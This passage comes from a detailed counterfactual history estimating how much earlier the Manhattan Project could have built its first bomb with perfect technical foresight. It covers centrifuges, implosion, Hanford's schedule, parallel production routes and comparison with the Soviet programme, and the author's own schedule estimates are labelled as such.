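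The six months of extra work are doubtful too. The project kept a small centrifuge effort going for 14 months after November 1942. According to Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, by early 1944 engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed, and pilot units had enriched uranium nearly as well as theory predicted. That is better progress than most histories suggest, and more money might have brought it sooner. But engineers would still have had to turn the prototype into a machine that factories could make by the thousand.

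The best support for Benford comes from the 1950s, when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer held prisoner in the Soviet Union, and his colleagues got a reliable centrifuge working. According to Wellerstein, the physicist Scott Kemp concluded that their few improvements solved nearly all the mechanical problems of the wartime machines. Like Ord, Kemp found that the improvements used engineering that already existed, and they needed no special materials. During the war, Jesse Beams led the experiments at the University of Virginia and a team at Columbia University designed a machine for industry, but neither group found the right design. If Kemp is right, foresight could have given it to them.

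### How many centrifuges, and how soon

Even with the design, the project would still have had to build the centrifuges. In 1942 Harold Urey, who led the work at Columbia University, estimated that a plant producing 100 g of nearly pure uranium-235 a day would need 6,000 of them. The electrical manufacturer Westinghouse offered to make 1,000 a month, starting six months after an order. By that autumn the experimental machine was separating only 60% as much as theory predicted, and the estimate for the same plant had risen to as many as 25,000 centrifuges. These figures are from the Department of Energy.

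They are enough for a rough test of the 1944 date. The 64 kg of enriched uranium shipped by mid-July 1945 contained about 52.5 kg of uranium-235. On Urey's first estimate, each thousand machines adds about 17 g a day. If every machine starts work when it arrives, output grows steadily, and the average over the whole period is half the final rate. After 14.4 months of deliveries, the plant has 14,400 machines making 240 g a day:

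438 days × 120 g a day on average = about 52.5 kg.

Adding the six months before the first delivery gives just over 20 months from the order. The table repeats the calculation with slower manufacture and with the less favourable estimate. The number of machines and Westinghouse's offer are historical. The slower deliveries are assumptions, and the results are this report's calculations.

| Machines needed for 100 g a day | Wait for first delivery | Deliveries a month | Enough for a bomb, if ordered on 13 August 1942 |
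|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 6 months | 1,000 | Late April 1944 |
| 6,000 | 12 months | 500 | Late April 1945 |
| 25,000 | 6 months | 1,000 | Late July 1945 |
| 25,000 | 12 months | 500 | Early 1947 |

A bomb in the spring of 1944 is arithmetically possible, but only if Westinghouse had delivered everything it offered and the centrifuges had worked as well as Urey first hoped. With the performance engineers saw in 1942, the centrifuge plant would have finished at almost the same time as the real project. It is not clear how many Zippe-type centrifuges an equivalent plant would have needed.

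Opening a second factory to double production from 1,000 machines a month to 2,000 would have shortened the delivery period by only 29%, from 14.4 months to 10.2 (own calculation). The period is inversely proportional to the square root of the monthly rate, because the machines that arrive last have little time to produce anything.

### The objection from materials and manufacture

Popp and colleagues are far more pessimistic about the centrifuge. They argue that modern machines came from a decades-long collaboration between Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, whose success depended on many years of materials development. A country that started in the autumn of 1941 would have had only a fraction of the time needed for a similar breakthrough, even without counting the time to build and run a plant. Reed is one of the paper's three authors, so they raised this objection knowing how far the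 American machines got.

Popp and colleagues are writing about Germany, though, where shortages and bombing disrupted the work, and the United States had much more industry to spare. They also seem to mean a different machine from Kemp's. The centrifuges that now produce the world's cheapest enriched uranium may well have needed years of work on materials, but a wartime plant did not have to be cheap and had to run for only a year or two. Both accounts could therefore be right if Popp and colleagues are describing what it took to make centrifuges economical and Kemp is describing what it took to make them work at all.

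Foresight removes the search in either case. The planner would know which design stays stable at speed, which of the materials available in 1942 is strong enough, and how to stop the gas from leaking or corroding the parts. Historically, learning this took years of trial and error. If the materials programme mainly tested one candidate after another, foresight removes most of that work too.

Even knowing the right material, however, the project would still have had to obtain it. If no mill made the best material in quantity in 1942, the project would have had to build one or accept a weaker material and slower machines, and so more of them. Precision manufacture would have been an even harder obstacle. Britain's MAUD committee had doubted the centrifuge in 1941 because it needed a standard of machining that only laboratory instruments had reached. Each of more than ten thousand machines would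 have had to spin at very high speed for months without failing, and factories would have had to find skilled machinists, train them and inspect their work.

The other plants give some idea of what American industry could do. S-50's suppliers made more than 2,000 long columns to fine tolerances in about six months, starting from finished drawings. But only two of the 23 companies the project approached took the job, and the columns leaked badly enough to hold back production for months, even though they had no moving parts. The slugs at Hanford are more encouraging, because the share that passed inspection rose from a few percent to over 90% once workers had the right method. A centrifuge is much more complicated than a slug, so its makers would probably have needed longer to reach a good pass rate.

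A middle case assumes three months for drawings and a contract, nine more before the first centrifuges arrive, and then 750 a month that perform as Urey first estimated. That gives enough uranium for a bomb around the end of 1944 (own estimate). The date could easily be off by six months either way, because nobody has mass-produced centrifuges with the tools of 1942. The estimated date is two or three months earlier than the existing Oak Ridge plants could have managed with foresight, and about a month later than the likely date for plutonium.

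## Whether bomb design would have become the slowest step

If Hanford had delivered its first 6.2 kg of plutonium at the end of May 1944, a year early, but nobody had known any more physics, Los Alamos would have had no bomb to put it in. Its staff still planned to fire plutonium from a gun, which could not have worked, and they did not settle on an implosion design until March 1945. Knowing the answers about the bomb itself in advance would therefore have saved more time the earlier the plutonium arrived.

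### Why the plutonium gun failed

When Los Alamos began work in April 1943, the gun looked like the safe choice for both materials because it seemed simpler to engineer and much more certain than the alternatives, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021). Deke Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance, gave implosion a low priority, and the physicist Seth Neddermeyer ran the first tests of it in relative obscurity, according to the Department of Energy. Interest grew after the mathematician John von Neumann visited in late 1943 and argued that a faster implosion would work better and need less material.

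Plutonium-240 forms in a reactor when an atom of plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting. Some plutonium-240 atoms split on their own and release neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, those neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would blow apart with little effect. Chemists could not remove the plutonium-240, because it is the same element as plutonium-239. Implosion brings the material together much faster, so stray neutrons have less time to start the reaction early.

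The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of the problem, but nobody could measure it properly without plutonium from a reactor, because the earlier samples came from laboratory cyclotrons and contained far less plutonium-240. *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (Morgan, 2021) reports that the pilot reactor's first sample reached Los Alamos in April 1944. Emilio Segrè's group then found that it split spontaneously at five times the rate they had expected, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July.

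If Hanford had started a year earlier, its first plutonium would have reached Los Alamos in February 1944, two months before the pilot reactor's sample did. At their actual pace, the staff would have abandoned the gun design in May 1944 and had an implosion bomb around May 1945. A year's gain at Hanford would have brought the plutonium bomb forward by only about two months (own estimate).

### Reorganising around implosion

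Robert Oppenheimer ordered "all possible priority" for implosion on 20 July 1944. Two new divisions formally began work on 14 August, one on the physics of the device and one on its explosives. Staff ran hundreds of experiments over about the next nine months, and Carr describes them struggling to develop a reliable detonator and a circuit that could fire dozens of them at once. *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) notes that the computing work on implosion had already begun well before that summer.

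On 7 August 1944 Groves told the Army's Chief of Staff that implosion bombs would be ready in the second quarter of 1945, if the experiments went well, and a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945. By 23 April 1945 he was reporting that scientific difficulties had ruled out an implosion bomb in late spring, and that the bomb would need more material than planned. According to Gosling, the laboratory had approved a design in March and set the test for 4 July. The test took place on 16 July, 12 days later than planned.

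Groves predicted the uranium bomb's date almost exactly, a year in advance. The implosion forecast slipped by at least two weeks. This would be expected if uranium production was setting the uranium bomb's date and unfinished research was still affecting the implosion bomb's.

### How much time the wrong design cost

Implosion remained a secondary project for Los Alamos's first 15 months. This delayed the Manhattan Project by far less than 15 months, because Hanford had no plutonium to deliver during that time.

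Los Alamos had enough plutonium for a bomb on 30 May 1945 and exploded it 47 days later. Even with a finished design, the staff would have needed some of that time to make the plutonium into metal, shape it and assemble the device. The third implosion bomb shows how fast they could do this with practice. By Wellerstein's figures, Los Alamos had received 18.7 kg of plutonium by 1 August, just enough for three bombs if each used 6.2 kg. On 10 August Groves (1945) expected to ship the third bomb's final components on the 12th or 13th, which is 11 or 12 days after the plutonium arrived, assuming none was being used for other work (own calculation).

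A crew making its first plutonium core would have worked more slowly than the August pace. The late design delayed the project by nearly four weeks if that crew would have needed three weeks, or by five weeks if it could have matched the August pace (own estimates).

The 15-month wrong turn therefore delayed the first bomb by about a month, mostly because Hanford's plutonium was also late. If Hanford had been run with foresight, its plutonium would probably have been ready by the beginning of December 1944, and the same wrong turn would have left it unused for more than seven months (own calculation). A planner with perfect foresight about reactors but none about implosion would have gained very little, because good explosive blocks were still scarce in July 1945.

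### What foresight would leave to be made

With perfect foresight, Los Alamos would have worked on implosion from April 1943. It would have skipped the plutonium gun and most of the experiments but still have had to make the parts.

The explosives would probably have taken longest. The bomb used thousands of pounds of them, in large, precisely shaped blocks that had to fit together. On 12 July 1945 Los Alamos needed two complete sets, one for the test device and one for a trial implosion without plutonium. Carr reports that it did not have enough good blocks for both. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, spent most of a night repairing faulty ones by hand. With foresight, Los Alamos would have known the right casting methods, just as Hanford would have known how to make its slugs, but workers would still have needed buildings, moulds and months of practice.

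The actual schedule gives a rough range for how long this would have taken. Eleven months passed between the creation of the explosives division and the assembly of the test device, including the time spent finding the design. About four of those months came after the design was approved, when the workshops and trained staff were already in place. If Los Alamos had spent the rest of 1943 recruiting and building, and then taken four to eleven months, it would have had everything except the plutonium ready between the end of April and the end of November 1944 (own estimate).

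That would have been soon enough for plutonium arriving in early December, though only barely if the work had gone slowly. It might have been too late for the shortest case at Hanford, in which the reactor receives its first slug in January 1944 and the plutonium could arrive around the end of June. Bomb manufacture could then have become the slowest step, unless the government had also opened the laboratory some months earlier. Nothing about the site or the staff seems to rule out an earlier opening in the scenario with answers and early commitment.

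Plutonium metalworking depended more directly on deliveries. Moving the chemists and metallurgists to Los Alamos took the rest of 1943, according to *The Taming of Plutonium* (Martz, Freibert and Clark, 2021). On 2 March 1944 two of them made the first piece of plutonium metal visible without magnification, a 20-milligram button. In May 1945 the group made 3.33 kg. Los Alamos had received that much by about 17 May, so the metalworkers were at most about two weeks behind the deliveries at the end of the month (own calculation).

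The gun had made the chemists' work harder because it required extraordinarily pure plutonium. Martz and colleagues write that the chemists had nearly met the original purity goals when the gun was abandoned and the goals became unnecessary. With foresight, they could have skipped that effort and known from the start how plutonium metal behaves, which had confused everyone for a year. They would still have had to practise on uranium, as they did historically, until the pilot reactor or Hanford supplied plutonium. The need for plutonium to practise on is another reason to keep the pilot reactor.

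Aircraft and crews do not affect the date of the first usable bomb as defined here, but they would have affected when the Army could drop it. The Army began modifying a prototype B-29 bomber in November 1943. Bomb models were ready for drop tests by March 1944, including one for the 17-foot plutonium gun that Los Alamos later abandoned. Crews started training in September 1944 and moved to the Pacific island of Tinian in June 1945, according to Gosling. Since this took nine months, the Army would have had to start training crews around March 1944 to be ready for a bomb that December. The crews trained with dummy bombs, so they could have started before a real one existed.

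### The uranium gun

The uranium bomb's design was ready before its uranium, with about five months of slack (own calculation). Gosling records that Los Alamos froze the design in February 1945. Oak Ridge did not finish shipping the uranium until mid-July, and crews completed the bomb two weeks later, on 31 July.

If the uranium had arrived a year early, in July 1944, the design would have been about seven months late. But the staff could probably have finished sooner, since they had little reason to hurry in 1944, when they could see how slowly uranium was accumulating. With foresight, they could have settled the design in 1943 and made the parts well before Oak Ridge could plausibly have supplied the uranium.

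The drawback of the gun design was that it used a lot of uranium. Norman Ramsey, a Los Alamos physicist, warned in a memo that bombs would be available so rarely that their military effect would probably be small. Wellerstein estimates that there would not have been enough uranium for a second gun bomb until mid-September 1945. That was a serious objection for a government that wanted several bombs, but it matters much less to how soon the first could have been ready.

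### Whether anyone would need the July test

A planner certain of success would not need to test the design. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the Trinity test, gave two reasons for it, both of which depend on doubt about whether the bomb would work. The step from laboratory experiments and theory to a working bomb was enormous, and a failure over enemy territory would lose the surprise and might give the enemy a large amount of plutonium.

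However, some of that doubt was about workmanship, and a planner who knew the right design still could not be sure that a particular bomb matched it. In a rehearsal with ordinary explosives in May 1945, a stray electrical signal set off the charge a quarter of a second early. A careful planner would still have checked the detonators, circuits and explosive blocks, and might have kept the trial implosion without plutonium. Los Alamos did much the same for the uranium bomb, testing every component thoroughly but never the whole weapon. Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb* (2025) quotes Groves's memoir, in which he wrote that nobody ever considered a full test.

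So the government was willing to use an untested bomb if its experts were confident enough. It may have been less willing to do so for implosion, a far stranger design, on the word of someone who could not point to experiments. Groves ordered the test for 16 July because Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the United States had a working bomb. Anders (1988), in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, adds that the explosion proved the project had not been an expensive failure. One person's certainty would not have served either purpose, because both required evidence that other people would believe.

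The government would presumably still have insisted on the test under answers only, but would have skipped it under answers and early commitment. Skipping it would have brought the first usable bomb forward by only a few days, because crews had assembled the device by 14 July and time is counted only until a working bomb exists. The test made more difference to the second bomb, because it used about 6 kg of plutonium, which took about a month to replace at the delivery rate of June and July (own calculation). Preparing for the test also took up staff who might otherwise have worked on the bomb, though there doesn't seem to be any measure of how much that slowed the work.

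### Designs that need less material

One of von Neumann's arguments for implosion was that bombs needing less material could be ready earlier. The argument is sound, but the time saved depends on how quickly the plants are delivering:

days saved = material no longer needed ÷ material delivered per day.

The table applies this to halving the fissile material in each wartime bomb, which saves 3.1 kg of plutonium or 32 kg of enriched uranium. The rates come from Wellerstein's figures for Los Alamos, and the last two columns are this report's calculations.

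| Material and period in 1945 | Delivered per day (g) | Days saved by halving the need |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, 18 April to 9 May | 43 | 72 |
| Plutonium, 16 to 30 May | 236 | 13 |
| Plutonium, 30 May to 1 August | 195 | 16 |
| Enriched uranium, 25 March to 17 July | 284 | 113 |
| Enriched uranium, 2 to 30 December | 1,853 | 17 |

Halving the plutonium needed for the first bomb would have saved about two weeks, because Los Alamos had 3.1 kg by 16 May 1945 and 6.4 kg by 30 May. It would have saved the 72 days in the first row only if deliveries had stayed at their start-up level, but they rose more than fivefold in mid-May. Halving the need again would have saved only one more week, because the laboratory had 1.6 kg by 9 May. The first batch would still have had to go through irradiation and cooling, however little plutonium the bomb needed.

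Foresight would not have done much to speed up plutonium production in a reactor. Even at full power, one Hanford reactor needed more than two weeks to make 3.1 kg of plutonium (own calculation).

Uranium is the exception. Half the amount used in the gun bomb was available on 25 March 1945, nearly four months before the full amount and nine weeks before there was enough plutonium for a bomb. If Los Alamos had known in advance how to make an implosion bomb with 32 kg of uranium, an illustrative figure, Oak Ridge could have supplied the material for the first bomb that spring, even with the plants running at their actual rates. If foresight had sped up Hanford as well, enough plutonium would again have been available first.

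Changing the design partway through would have offset part of the gain. In *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, Groves (1945) considered switching to bombs that combined uranium and plutonium. He expected the switch to set the project back ten days at first, a loss it would make up in about a month, and decided to wait. A planner who chose the combined design at the start would have avoided the setback. According to Wellerstein, the combined cores that the United States tested in 1948 probably held less than half as much plutonium as the wartime bomb. At the 1945 rate of deliveries, enough plutonium for such a core would have arrived two to three weeks sooner (own calculation).

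## The shortest schedule under each set of rules

With every technical answer available in August 1942 and nothing else changed, the first bomb could probably have been ready in late January 1945, a little under six months earlier than it was. If the government had also believed the answers and acted on them at once, the date would have been about mid-November 1944. Letting the planner choose the plants as well would have saved only about four more weeks (own calculations). Any of these dates could be wrong by several months. They come from a single schedule of all the steps, which gives a smaller saving than adding up the gains on each step because much of the work went on at the same time.

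### The steps and their lengths

The table gives each step's length in weeks. The low column assumes nearly everything goes well, and the middle column uses the likely cases. For most steps, the high column assumes foresight saves only half as much as in the middle column. All figures are this report's estimates or calculations from historical dates.

| Step | Has to wait for | Actual | Low | Middle | High |
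|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment, to DuPont's contract | Government and company | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Site, from contract to opening | Contract | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reactor drawings, from contract to release | Contract | 41 | 21 | 26 | 30 |
| Reactor construction, from site opening to first slug | Site, drawings, workers | 78 | 44 | 61 | 70 |
| Loading and tests | Reactor, slugs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
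| Start-up and irradiation | Loaded reactor | 28 | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| Cooling | Discharged slugs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Separation and shipment of the last batch | Cooled slugs, separation plant | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation plant, from site opening to completion | Site, drawings, workers | 93 | 65 | 83 | 88 |
| Processing and delivering a bomb's worth, if slugs are waiting | Separation plant | | 9 | 11 | 13 |
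| Bomb parts other than plutonium, from August 1942 | Los Alamos | 152 | 89 | 105 | 120 |
| Metalworking and assembly | Plutonium, other parts | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

With early commitment, the contract comes after 9 weeks instead of 19. Start-up and irradiation share a row because plutonium is already forming in the slugs while operators raise the power.

How long it takes to process a bomb's worth of slugs depends on T plant's capacity. According to the National Park Service, DuPont designed it to process one ton of irradiated uranium a day. At that rate, the roughly 41 tons needed for the first bomb would take six weeks, and the last plutonium would reach Los Alamos about three weeks later. The middle case adds two weeks of practice, which may not be enough for a crew running the first plant of its kind.

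Sources disagree about when reactor construction began. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* gives 7 June 1943, which is 15 months before the first fuel slug was loaded (own calculation). The Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020) gives a start in October and a duration of 11 months. The table avoids this choice by counting from the opening of the site, so its figure includes the months when DuPont was mainly building a camp.

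### Adding up the longest path

The steps that led to the actual test add up to 153 weeks, which is the true length of the project to within a few days:

19 + 12 + 78 + 2 + 28 + 5 + 2 + 7 = 153 weeks.

With answers only, the same chain in the middle case is much shorter:

19 + 12 + 61 + 2 + 20 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 124 weeks.

That would put the first bomb at the end of December 1944. But the separation plant has a chain of its own, which runs from the contract and the site through building the plant to processing the slugs:

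19 + 12 + 83 + 11 + 3 = 128 weeks.

The longer chain of tasks sets the finish date, so the bomb is ready in late January 1945. In reality, the separation plant could have been finished later without delaying the bomb, because B Reactor took so long to produce enough plutonium. Foresight removes most of the reactor's delay but speeds up the separation plant much less, because its builders were short of workers and beds.

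The next table repeats the calculation for each set of rules. When the rules allow a free choice of plant, the calculation assumes that workers released from Oak Ridge finish the separation plant six weeks sooner. The last column gives the middle estimate for a uranium gun bomb, including two weeks for final assembly.

| Rules | Low | Middle | High | Weeks saved (low, middle, high) | What sets the middle date | Uranium bomb |
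|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | End of August 1944 | Late January 1945 | Mid-April 1945 | 46, 25, 14 | Separation plant | Late March 1945 |
| Answers and early commitment | Late June 1944 | Mid-November 1944 | Early February 1945 | 56, 35, 24 | Separation plant | Mid-January 1945 |
| Answers and free choice of plant | Mid-May 1944 | Mid-October 1944 | Early February 1945 | 62, 39, 24 | Reactor | Mid-January 1945, from centrifuges |

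In the high cases, the reactor chain is longer under all three sets of rules. The low cases need a good camp, quick construction and a fast start-up together, so they are less likely than any one of their assumptions. In the low case with a free choice of plant, the reactor, the separation plant and the bomb parts would all be ready within about a week of each other, so shortening only one of them further would gain almost nothing.

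The reactor drawings, which were slow in reality, no longer determine the date in any of these cases. In the middle case with answers only, DuPont would release the drawings about three weeks before the site had enough beds and workers to use them. Bomb parts have around 20 weeks of slack in that case.

With answers only, the uranium bomb is ready about eight weeks after the plutonium bomb. The gap is the same with early commitment if Oak Ridge also starts ten weeks sooner. Uranium would come first if Hanford slipped by more than about eight weeks while Oak Ridge kept to its schedule. It would also come first if Oak Ridge did as well as it plausibly could and Hanford did only moderately well. In that case, with answers only, a uranium bomb could be ready around the end of December 1944, about four weeks before the plutonium one. Which bomb would be ready first is therefore much less certain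 than the rough size of the saving.

### Changing the assumptions

All these variations start from the middle case with answers and early commitment, in which the first bomb is ready in mid-November 1944 (own calculations).

| Change | First bomb | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Construction at Hanford takes three months longer | Mid-January 1945, using uranium | 8 weeks later |
| No early commitment | Late January 1945 | 10 weeks later |
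| Slugs cool for 16 days instead of 37 | Mid-November 1944 | None |
| Oak Ridge's workers speed up the separation plant | Mid-October 1944 | 4 weeks earlier |
| Oak Ridge's workers and 16 days of cooling | Early October 1944 | 6 weeks earlier |
| The clock starts on 1 January 1942 | Early April 1944 | 32 weeks earlier |

If construction for the plutonium bomb takes three months longer, the first bomb is delayed by only eight weeks, because the uranium bomb is ready before the delayed plutonium bomb. Without Oak Ridge, which supplies the uranium, the delay would be the full three months. Having two routes would not help if construction at Oak Ridge also ran three months late, and the same shortage of pipefitters could easily slow both.

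Shorter cooling does not shorten the schedule by itself. The slugs would be safe to handle three weeks sooner, but they would then wait for the separation plant. Discharging them earlier could even lengthen the schedule, because the plant would have more tons to process. With extra workers from Oak Ridge, shorter cooling saves two weeks but releases far more radioactive iodine.

Starting in January 1942 shortens the schedule most, but only if the government also acts on the answers. Some time could have been saved before August. In *Conant & the Bomb*, Hershberg writes that Roosevelt authorised a transfer to the Army in March 1942, while the civilian research office still had to decide which production method to hand over. The "somewhat sluggish" transfer then took much of the summer. A trusted answer in January would have settled the choice of method at once.

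Even so, April 1944 is probably optimistic for that start. It depends on the government finding a contractor within nine weeks, when the United States had only just entered the war and the Army had no organisation for the job. Every month lost in setting up that organisation would make the date a month later.

### How much came from answers and how much from decisions

In the middle case with early commitment, foresight saves 35 weeks. Having the answers saves 25 of those weeks, or about 70%, and deciding sooner saves the other ten. If the clock starts in January 1942, foresight saves 67 weeks, measured against the date of the actual test. The answers still save 25 weeks, but earlier decisions now save 42, or a little over 60% (own calculations).

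This division depends on adding the answers first. If DuPont had instead signed in October 1942 with no extra knowledge, it might have finished B Reactor in early July 1944, but few slugs passed inspection before August. Los Alamos would still have had to give up the plutonium gun and develop implosion. Deciding ten weeks earlier has its full effect only if the project's leaders already know what to build, so without that knowledge it would probably have saved much less than ten weeks.

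Even with foresight, construction takes up most of the schedule. In the middle case with early commitment, the first bomb takes 118 weeks, including 83 from the opening of the site to the completion of the separation plant (own calculation). Large crews start work on that plant only about halfway through the 83 weeks. More labour and housing in 1943 would therefore have shortened the schedule more than almost any further technical improvement.

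### Why the project backed several routes

Paying for four ways to make fissile material was sensible in 1942 because nobody could tell which would be quickest, though it looks wasteful with perfect foresight. Conant wrote to Bush that May that all five methods then under study looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might make the time each took to reach production differ by six months or a year. Discarding some of them could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), a study of the project's management, quotes the letter.

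A simple calculation shows what the extra routes were worth. Suppose each route is equally likely to finish on time, six months late or a year late, and a delay on one tells you nothing about the others. The average delay to the first success is then:

6 months × (chance that every route is at least 6 months late + chance that every route is 12 months late).

For a single route this gives 6 × (2/3 + 1/3) = 6 months. Two routes bring the average down to 3.3 months, three to 2, and four to about 1.3 (own calculations). The delays are only an illustration based on Conant's letter, but the diminishing returns match what RAND Corporation economists found in the 1950s. According to Lenfle, their research suggested that routes beyond the first three or four add little.

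In this example, pursuing three routes instead of one saves four months on average. The plants at Oak Ridge slowed Hanford by competing for workers, but in the schedule above, releasing those workers gains only about four weeks. So the project accepted a delay of perhaps a month to protect against a much longer one. The protection was probably weaker than calculated, because a shortage of skilled labour or copper could delay several routes at once.

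The engineers' rankings also show how risky it would have been to pick only one method. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942) summarised a review that gave gaseous diffusion the best overall chance of success. The reviewers thought reactors might produce results soonest. They considered the electromagnetic method impractical at its existing capacity, because a plant making a kilogram a day would need at least 22,000 separating units. They wanted only a small electromagnetic plant, to make material for measurements. Yet the electromagnetic plant did most of the enrichment for the first uranium bomb, and gaseous diffusion contributed late. If the government had backed only gaseous diffusion, it would probably have had no bomb in the summer of 1945.

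Backing only plutonium would have worked in the end, but the project's leaders would have lacked the uranium programme's bomb design, the only one they could trust from the summer of 1944 until implosion was ready.

Lenfle argues that the usual view of parallel methods as competitors misses part of their benefit. Because Groves and Oppenheimer had kept several methods going, they could also combine them, as they did when they added thermal diffusion. Abernathy and Rosenbloom, in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, likewise count keeping options open as a benefit, along with better information and insurance against failure.

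### What dropping the other routes would free

Never building the Oak Ridge enrichment plants would have saved most of the money. Ord attributes about 60% of the budget to separating uranium, including 25% for the electromagnetic plant and 27% for gaseous diffusion. Cancelling gaseous diffusion in 1945 would have saved very little, because 89% of its cost went into building the plant.

It would also have freed construction workers and a lot of electricity. According to Popp and colleagues, Oak Ridge was using nearly 1% of the electricity generated in the United States by the end of the war. But little of this would have eased the shortages at Hanford, so giving up more than half the project's spending brings the first bomb forward by only about four weeks.

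Some of the workers were already at Hanford. A single bomb required only one reactor and one separation plant, so postponing the other two reactors would have freed pipefitters there. The Army would not have liked this, because Bush's report called for one powerful bomb "plus the ability to follow it up with others", and fewer reactors would have meant a longer wait for the second and third.

Foresight would also have made much of the research unnecessary. Atomic Archive reproduces the plutonium chapter of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official 1945 account by the physicist Henry Smyth. In it, Smyth judged that a large percentage of the results obtained between the end of 1942 and the end of 1944 would never serve their original purpose. Scientists had to investigate every possible cause of failure, even the unlikely ones. This work heavily burdened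 a small number of very able people, but most of it ran alongside construction, so it delayed the project less than the effort involved would suggest.

### Published estimates of an earlier bomb

A forecast from the time offers a rough check on the schedule. Hershberg reports that the heads of the research programmes met Conant on 23 May 1942 and informally predicted six bombs by July 1944, or possibly by January. July 1944 was about 25 months away, and the middle case with early commitment takes 27 months to produce one bomb (own calculations). The forecast was therefore too optimistic even for a project with perfect foresight. The scientists made it months before DuPont had looked at the plans for a plutonium plant.

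By December the forecasts were more cautious. Besides the forecast for the first half of 1945 that Bush gave Roosevelt, his report gave an "extremely small" chance that production of one bomb a month could begin before June 1944, and a somewhat better chance that it could begin before January 1945. Both estimates assumed the highest priority for materials and workers. Perfect foresight resembles the good luck of having every technical guess turn out right, so the committee's earliest date should be comparable with the low cases here. The low case with early commitment is late June 1944. The two dates may agree partly by accident, since the committee had helium-cooled reactors in mind and expected a bomb to need 25 kg of material.

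The best-known estimate by a historian comes from Wellerstein (2013), in *Would the atomic bomb have been used against Germany?* He writes that if the Americans had become convinced in 1940, not 1941, that a bomb was worth pursuing seriously, it "might have been ready by July 1944". Wellerstein does not work out a schedule. He moves both the start of the serious programme and its finish a year earlier, on the grounds that the starting date mattered most. The estimate includes no saving from better answers, because it assumes that the scientists would have found the same answers just as quickly.

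Ulvr (2024), in *Bez roznětu*, a Czech study of alternative histories of the bomb, disputes this and thinks the bomb was unlikely to have been ready even months earlier. Ulvr overstates Wellerstein's confidence, attributing to him the claim that the bomb could "easily" have been ready by July 1944. But he reasonably objects that the Manhattan Project drew on earlier British and American research, and that a programme that started a year sooner would have had less of it to use. Ulvr also denies that the Americans neglected the bomb in 1940, pointing out that their uranium committee had received hundreds of thousands of dollars by July.

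The objection about earlier research seems stronger than the one about money. A few hundred thousand dollars was tiny compared with what the plants would cost, and Ord describes the American effort of those years as stuck in a badly run committee with few resources. An earlier start might have let scientists do the same research faster, but probably not by enough to finish the project a full year earlier. The objection does not apply under perfect foresight, because the planner already has the results of that research.

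Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, guessed that the bomb could have been ready around the spring of 1944. According to Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, he told a Senate committee in December 1945 that rules against scientists discussing each other's work had delayed it by 18 months. He argued that the Americans didn't realise they could make enough uranium-235 until British scientists told them in mid-1941. If they had realised it in the autumn of 1940, he thought, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

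The gap between those two dates is only about nine months (own calculation), so it explains at most half of Szilard's delay. He was also arguing against secrecy while Congress was deciding how to control atomic research, which gave him a reason to estimate the delay on the high side. Still, the schedule above leaves out his point that a scientist can't use an answer a colleague already has if he isn't allowed to hear it. This may account for some of the Manhattan Project's ignorance.

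In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, Benford also says that keeping the centrifuge would have produced a bomb in the spring of 1944. He has written in Boing Boing that the physicist Edward Teller thought an earlier bomb possible, but he gives no date or reasoning from Teller. On the most favourable figures for centrifuges, an order in mid-October 1942 would have produced the first bomb in about mid-July 1944 (own calculation). For a bomb in the spring, the factories would have had to receive their order in the summer of 1942 or earlier and deliver every machine on time.

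## Programmes that began with many of the answers

The Soviet Union came closest to testing these estimates. When it began its crash programme in August 1945, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had just shown that atomic bombs worked, and Soviet spies had obtained details of the American plutonium bomb. The project, run by Stalin's security chief Lavrentiy Beria, gave priority to copying that bomb, according to the encyclopedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project*. The copy exploded on 29 August 1949, four years after the crash programme began, while the Americans had taken 35 months with far fewer answers at the start.

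At first sight, the answers saved no time at all. But the two projects were slow at different points.

| Stage | United States (months) | Soviet Union (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the large programme to the first experimental reactor | 3.5 | about 16 |
| First experimental reactor to the first production reactor | 22 | about 17.5 |
| First production reactor to the first test | 9.5 | 14.5 |
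| Total | 35 | 48 |

All the lengths are this report's calculations. The Soviet experimental reactor, F-1, started in late 1946. The production reactor, reactor A, started on 10 June 1948, according to *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011).

The Soviet project took 13 months longer overall, and almost all of that difference had built up before F-1 ran. The Soviets were then about four months quicker than the Americans in going from a small reactor to a large one, the stage where a proven design should help most. But Reactor A was an easier job than B Reactor, since it was planned for 100 megawatts instead of 250. Some of the work on it may also have begun before F-1 started, so the boundary between the two stages is rough.

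### Uranium and trust

The main reason for the slow start seems to have been a shortage of uranium. Ord reports that by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. The Manhattan Project had been able to buy rich ore already stored in New York, while the Soviet Union had to develop mines in East Germany and Tajikistan. The Soviet Union also seized uranium in defeated Germany, which Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, judged had brought reactor A forward by about a year. Without that uranium the first test might have come in the summer of 1950 (own calculation).

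Soviet industry also struggled to make pure graphite and pure uranium metal in quantity. A spy could report how pure the graphite had to be, but the Soviets still had to build a factory to make it, just after losing much of their industry to the war.

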